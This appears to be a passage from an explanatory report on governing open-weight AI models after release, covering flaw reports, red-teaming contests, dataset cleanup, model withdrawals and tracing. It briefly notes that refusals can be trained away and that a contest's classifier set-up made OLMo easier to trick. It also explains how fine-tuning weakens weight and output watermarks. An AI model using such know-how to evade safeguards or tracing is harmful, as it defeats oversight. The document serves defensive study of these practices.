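Training gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the earlier estimate, so a modifier would need about 10²⁴ to become a provider. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. If the clinic team trains its four-billion-weight model on 6 million tokens, it uses 6 × 4 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the lowest of these limits.

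The rule spares small projects from paperwork, but it is based on how much computing power a developer uses rather than how dangerous the resulting model is. Training away a model's refusals takes little computing power, so a person who does that and publishes the result will almost never count as a provider, while someone who uses a lot of computing power to teach a model Swahili might.

The Act has a separate rule for complete AI systems. Someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, however little computing power they used. This would apply, for example, to someone who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. The rule matches the danger better than one based on computing power, but it covers only the uses that lawmakers have listed.

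### Does responsibility follow control?

In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, 2026), the founder of Drupal, open-source software for building websites, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The owner of a fraudulent website built on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reported security holes. Under this principle, AI model developers answer for training, testing and release. Product builders answer for what the model can access and which actions need approval, and users answer for deliberate misuse.

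The principle should apply to the control a developer has at the time of each decision. Otherwise, a developer could publish the weights, lose almost all control over the model, and use that as a defence. The original developer has complete control over whether to publish, and knows that it can't reverse the decision. It should therefore answer for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented before release, but not for everything that others later do with the model.

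The essay partly agrees, because the release of a model that would make catastrophic harm much easier might be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. A government could then block publication, but only with clear evidence that the release would greatly increase the danger compared with existing tools and that blocking it would help. The essay limits this exception to mass deaths and harm on a similar scale, and leaves fraud and abuse to rules for products and their users.

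Duties for those who build on the model work poorly when someone uses it at home to make intimate images, because nobody has built a product and the user may be impossible to identify. When no one downstream can step in, the developer's choices about training data and release deserve closer scrutiny, even if the harm is far from catastrophic.

Control is also of little use without information. OpenClaw's users chose which skills to install, but few could have known that a skill for handling PDFs would get full access to their accounts. The software's designers made that decision for them. Similarly, if the clinic team ships its messaging feature with approval switched on and explains why, a clinic that switches it off takes responsibility for what the model sends, but if the team ships it with approval switched off, the team shares the blame for wrong messages.

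## What developers can still do after release

Once clinics run the fictional summariser on their own laptops, the team learns of a flaw only if somebody reports it. Suppose a nurse notices that version 1.2 left a penicillin allergy out of a summary because a colleague wrote it as "PCN". The team can't correct the copies already in use, but it can take six steps.

| Step | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
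|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | People who notice a flaw and know where to write | People who don't notice, or who complain only to an app maker |
| Reproduce the flaw | Everyone running the same files and settings, because the result applies to them | People running altered versions, who need their own test |
| Warn users | Visitors to the model's page and people on a contact list | Offline clinics, and app users who don't know which model they use |
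| Publish a fix | People who choose to install it | Makers and users of derivatives based on the old version |
| Mark the old version | New visitors to the official page | People who have the files already or get them elsewhere |
| Ask platforms and hosts to withdraw it | New downloaders on that platform and customers of that host | Anyone with a private copy |

### Receiving and reproducing a report

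A useful fault report gives the exact version of the model, the software and settings, the input, the model's answer and the answer the person expected. A nurse who finds a fault in the model's answer about a patient should send an invented note that shows the same fault, so that no patient's record leaves the clinic.

A single omission proves little, because the model card reports 5 missed allergies or pregnancies in 300 notes full of abbreviations. The team therefore writes 50 notes that use "PCN" and 50 that spell out "penicillin". At the usual rate, the model would miss about one in each set. If it misses 18 in the "PCN" set and one in the other, the abbreviation is the problem. If it misses almost none in either set, the fault is probably in the clinic's template or settings, and retraining would not help.

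At an August 2024 contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference, it was also hard to tell a single bad answer from a systematic flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, and produced 200 reports over two days. They earned money by showing that the model did not behave as its documentation claimed, and a panel decided whether the documentation had to change. The panel paid out $7,400.

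The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown only one example of a known weakness. To keep people interested, it offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a general failure. Participants could mass-produce tricks and collect $50 for each, so after the first day the panel stopped paying for single prompts that merely disguised a harmful request. One security engineer found the changing rules frustrating but learned to gather broader evidence, and earned $2,350.

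While reviewing reports, the panel also found a mistake in the event's set-up. When OLMo's safety classifier detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal directly, which made the system easier to trick. A developer who had looked only at the weights would have missed this.

The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the attempts in which the model behaved well. The developer of a downloaded model has no such record and should ask people who report a problem how many attempts they made. Reviewing 200 reports at half an hour each would take 100 hours, so a volunteer project should begin with quick checks, such as whether the report names a version and whether the model card already describes the weakness.

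### Shared reports and legal protection

A flaw in one open model may also affect its derivatives and other developers' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that anyone who wanted to tell everyone affected often had to fill in many different forms. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

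FLARE-AI is a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems that draws on consultations with 49 experts in mid-2025. Someone who finds a flaw fills in one form, with six compulsory fields, and gets a machine-readable report. They can keep the report or have the tool send it to developers, security agencies and incident databases of their choice. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the normal process, because possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime, and explains where to report it.

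Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which developers of open models most need help with. The tool doesn't store reports centrally because a shared collection of unfixed flaws could attract attackers.

Some researchers hesitate to report flaws because they fear a ban or a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers promise to protect good-faith safety research from both. The idea reached policymakers through Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

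In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, published a standard promise for developers to adopt. Developers who adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else makes a claim against them. The promise builds partly on a US Justice Department policy, according to CyberScoop. Since 2022 the department has not sought charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research.

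HackerOne's promise covers only systems the adopting organisation owns or controls, so a model's developer can't use it to authorise tests on somebody else's hosting service. Researchers who have the weights can test the model on their own machines, where no company can suspend their account. But Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers still hinder good-faith tests with legal or technical obstacles. A developer can remove much of the doubt by stating in the model card that it welcomes such research, including private tests of altered copies.

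### Warning users and publishing a fix

A good warning identifies the affected versions and tells people what to do immediately. The clinic team could write: "Version 1.2 omits about one in three penicillin allergies written as PCN. Until you install version 1.3, check the full note for allergies." It should put this at the top of the model card and phone the clinics it knows about, since a laptop that is usually offline won't display an online notice.

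The quickest repair may be to change the team's code rather than the model's weights. The code already copies medication lines into the display unchanged, and it could do the same for any line that contains a known abbreviation for an allergy. If the team retrains the model instead, it has to repeat all its tests.

Each clinic then decides whether to install the new version. If 60% of clinics see the warning and half of those install version 1.3, 70% still use the faulty version. A clinic that fine-tuned version 1.2 on its own abbreviations has to repeat that work on version 1.3.

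A developer who learns of a security flaw must also decide when to make it public. Researchers usually tell a company privately first, so that it can repair its product before attackers learn the details. Hosts of an open model can repair their copies in that time, but some private copies will never be repaired, and a published attack would keep working on those. The developer should tell hosts privately a short time before publishing the warning and the remedy, and should not publish a working attack.

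The developer also has to decide what to do with the old files. Leaving them up with a clear label lets researchers compare versions and lets clinics repeat old results. This suits an ordinary fault, such as the missing allergies, but the case for taking the files down is stronger when they give people a dangerous ability. Even a prominent label won't warn anyone when a program automatically fetches one fixed version, because nobody looks at the page.

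### LAION-5B: a corrected dataset and uncorrected models

LAION, a non-profit research group, published LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to web images with accompanying text. Developers used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some links led to child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reports many hundreds of known images, along with new ones that outside organisations verified.

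LAION took the list down on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it (LAION, 2024). It complains that it learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. With earlier notice, LAION could have taken the list down sooner.

LAION's staff cleaned the list without opening the suspected links. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with fingerprints it had computed for its own images in early 2023, and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported as still working. It also removed about 65 million links (1.1% of the total) that an automatic filter rated very probably unsafe and whose text looked suspicious. It released the result, Re-LAION-5B,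 on 30 August 2024.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of those links were probably dead, but the figure covers only material the organisations had already catalogued. The fingerprints also match only identical files, so a resized copy of a known image would get through unless the automatic filter caught it.

People with the old list can compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one omits. The lists differ by tens of millions of links, most of them harmless, so the comparison doesn't give anyone a directory of illegal images. This is a good method of correction, but it depends on people with old copies hearing about it and making the deletions.

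The new list did not change models that developers had already trained on the old one. According to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024), Thiel praised LAION's improvements and called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. The company Runway had removed one of these, an older version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face on 29 August. Stanford had described it as the most popular model for generating explicit images. It had stayed easily available for eight months after the discovery, and Runway could not delete the copies people had made. To correct such a model, its developer would have to retrain it on clean data and then persuade people to switch.

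Thiel could find the links only because LAION had published its list, so the discovery isn't evidence that open datasets contain more illegal material than closed ones.

### Withdrawing a model: WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted it within hours. They explained that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process well, Android Authority reported. Before the deletion, several people had downloaded the model and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

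At least one host, OctoAI, also had the model. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the company put it online at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search of hosts for "WizardLM" could have missed it. OctoAI then tested the model for toxicity itself.

Microsoft had found only that the model was untested, not that it was dangerous. Deleting the official page removed the obvious place to publish a test result or a warning, and left unofficial copies as the main source of the model. A developer in this position could take down the files but keep the page, with a notice that explains what happened and an address for questions.

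A more recent withdrawal followed actual misuse. On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that can generate up to 90 minutes of speech with four speakers (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). Eleven days later it announced that people had used the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code. In another version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the project until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible", a condition no developer can meet once other people have copies of the files.

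Microsoft's project page still links to a smaller downloadable version of its speech-generating model, with 1.5 billion weights, but no longer lists the larger one, with 7 billion. Users have kept copies of the larger model, and one who posted a copy on Hugging Face thanks another user for the re-upload it came from. The removal probably put off some casual users, but Microsoft's notice gives no misuse figures that would show how many.

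Microsoft had more control over its next model, a real-time version released that December. The company supplied the voices in an embedded form to reduce the risk of deepfakes and asked people who wanted custom voices to contact it.

### How platforms decide what to remove

A developer can ask the platforms that distribute its model to block downloads, require users to apply for access, or add a warning. It can also ask them to switch off the model page's online demo, so that people without the skill or hardware to run the model themselves can't use it there. Companies that host the model for customers can do more, because when they replace a faulty version with a corrected one, all their customers get the fix at once, including those who never read a warning. The developer can only request these steps, and should include the checksums of the faulty files, the names of known copies and a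 clear reason.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* recounts that Hugging Face had no content policy to apply when a YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, uploaded GPT-4chan in 2022, so it had to improvise. Kilcher had fine-tuned an open model on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive first said the model could stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the demo and one-click deployment. The staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that a model is a tool, and researchers could indeed have used this one to study or detect hate speech.

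Casper and colleagues note that platforms hosting many models struggle to find and remove those that break their rules. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but may have to run a model many times to learn what it does. Checksums catch only exact re-uploads, and derivatives often lack the use restrictions that moderators might cite as grounds for removal.

This evidence consists of individual cases and general findings, so it can't show how often a platform removes one model and leaves an equivalent one online. Platforms could help by publishing the number of removals, the reasons for them, and how many removed models came back. Developers would then know whether a removal request is worth the effort.

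### Learning about use without central logs

Developers who can't see how people use their models have to rely on indirect signs.

**Downloads.** Hugging Face showed about 649,000 downloads for the real-time model in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection and 35,100 for the one with 1.5 billion weights. These counts don't measure how many people use the models. An automated test may download the same files every night, while a host can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Downloads may also rise after a warning, as people fetch the files again to check them.

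Platforms display derivative trees, which show which models people have made from others. Developers can learn what people want by watching for sudden growth in versions that don't refuse requests or versions for a new language. But the trees depend on what uploaders declare and leave out private models. They can also exaggerate activity, because one person may upload the same model at ten levels of compression.

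Users report faults on the project's public issues page, often with enough detail to reproduce them. These users tend to be programmers who know the model's name and write in the project's language. A nurse using an app built on the model is unlikely to post there, so a page with few reports is weak evidence that the model works.

A company that hosts a model can tell its developer how much people use it, how often requests fail and perhaps what kinds of task they involve, without sharing users' conversations. This data leaves out people who run their own copies, including anyone who does so to avoid monitoring.

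**Abuse on comparable online services.** Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study how people try to misuse similar models that companies run online, since people may be trying the same things with downloaded models. This can reveal a new kind of fraud early. But the threat of a ban changes what people attempt online, and a fall in abuse there may mean that abusers have moved to private copies.

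A developer can learn more by comparing signs with different weaknesses. If downloads double while host traffic and public issues stay flat, the increase is more likely to come from an automated system than from many new users. If hosts and online services both report the same new fraud, the developer has good reason to investigate even if nobody has complained.

Developers could also have each copy of the software send back information about its use. For the clinic team, this would undermine a main reason for choosing an open model, which is that records stay in the building. The team could instead let each clinic choose to send a monthly count of summaries and corrected errors, and show it the exact message before sending.

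### Tracing a model's descendants and its output

Uploaders often don't say where a model came from, so researchers have developed ways to trace its origin. Some developers train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then ask a suspected copy the same question. Others add a faint pattern to the model's weights. Researchers can also test whether two models were trained independently by comparing their weights statistically, which doesn't require a planted signal.

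Casper and colleagues find that comparing two models in this way takes little compute, but that mapping how the models on a whole platform are related would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods deal mainly with models that have a single parent, so they work poorly on merged models. They also work poorly when a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model with a different architecture, because the two models' weights don't correspond.

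Even a good test produces many false matches on a large platform. Suppose a developer compares its model with all 2.14 million models that Xu and colleagues catalogued on Hugging Face, and 500 of them are undeclared descendants. A test that finds 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of other models would flag 450 real descendants and about 2,140 unrelated models, so only about one match in six would be right.

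Watermarks in a model's output are meant to show that a text or image came from an AI system. In one common method for text, the software secretly divides the possible next tokens in half at each step and slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but a detector with access to the division can check for the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

Suppose a watermarked text of 200 tokens contains 140 favoured ones. Ordinary text would contain about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7, so 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average. Fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would contain that many by chance.

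This method works only if the person running the model also uses the watermarking software. A developer can ensure that on its own service, but not after someone downloads the model. For open models, researchers therefore try to train the preference into the weights. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which these watermarks could become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning, compression, merging or removal of some weights. Researchers still lack a standard test of how well different watermarks survive realistic combinations of these changes, so developers have no general figure for their reliability.

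Fine-tuning can make the signal too weak to detect in short texts without removing it entirely. If it cuts the favoured share from 70% to 55%, a text of 200 tokens contains about 110 favoured ones. Ordinary text reaches that number about 9% of the time, so a detector can't safely flag the text as AI-generated. Matching the original confidence would take 16 times as much text, or 3,200 tokens, because the excess over 50% has fallen to a quarter of its original size and the required length is inversely proportional to the square of that excess. The detector might still work on a long report but not on a scam message.

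Few developers appear to use these methods. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded open models of 2025 and found no mention of tracing, though some developers may use it without saying so.

Tse and colleagues see some value in tracing because it makes anonymous misuse harder and helps investigators after an incident, even though people can defeat it with some effort. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote a text. A match with a model is a reason to look further, so before asking a platform to remove somebody's work, the developer should compare the files directly and give the uploader a chance to explain.
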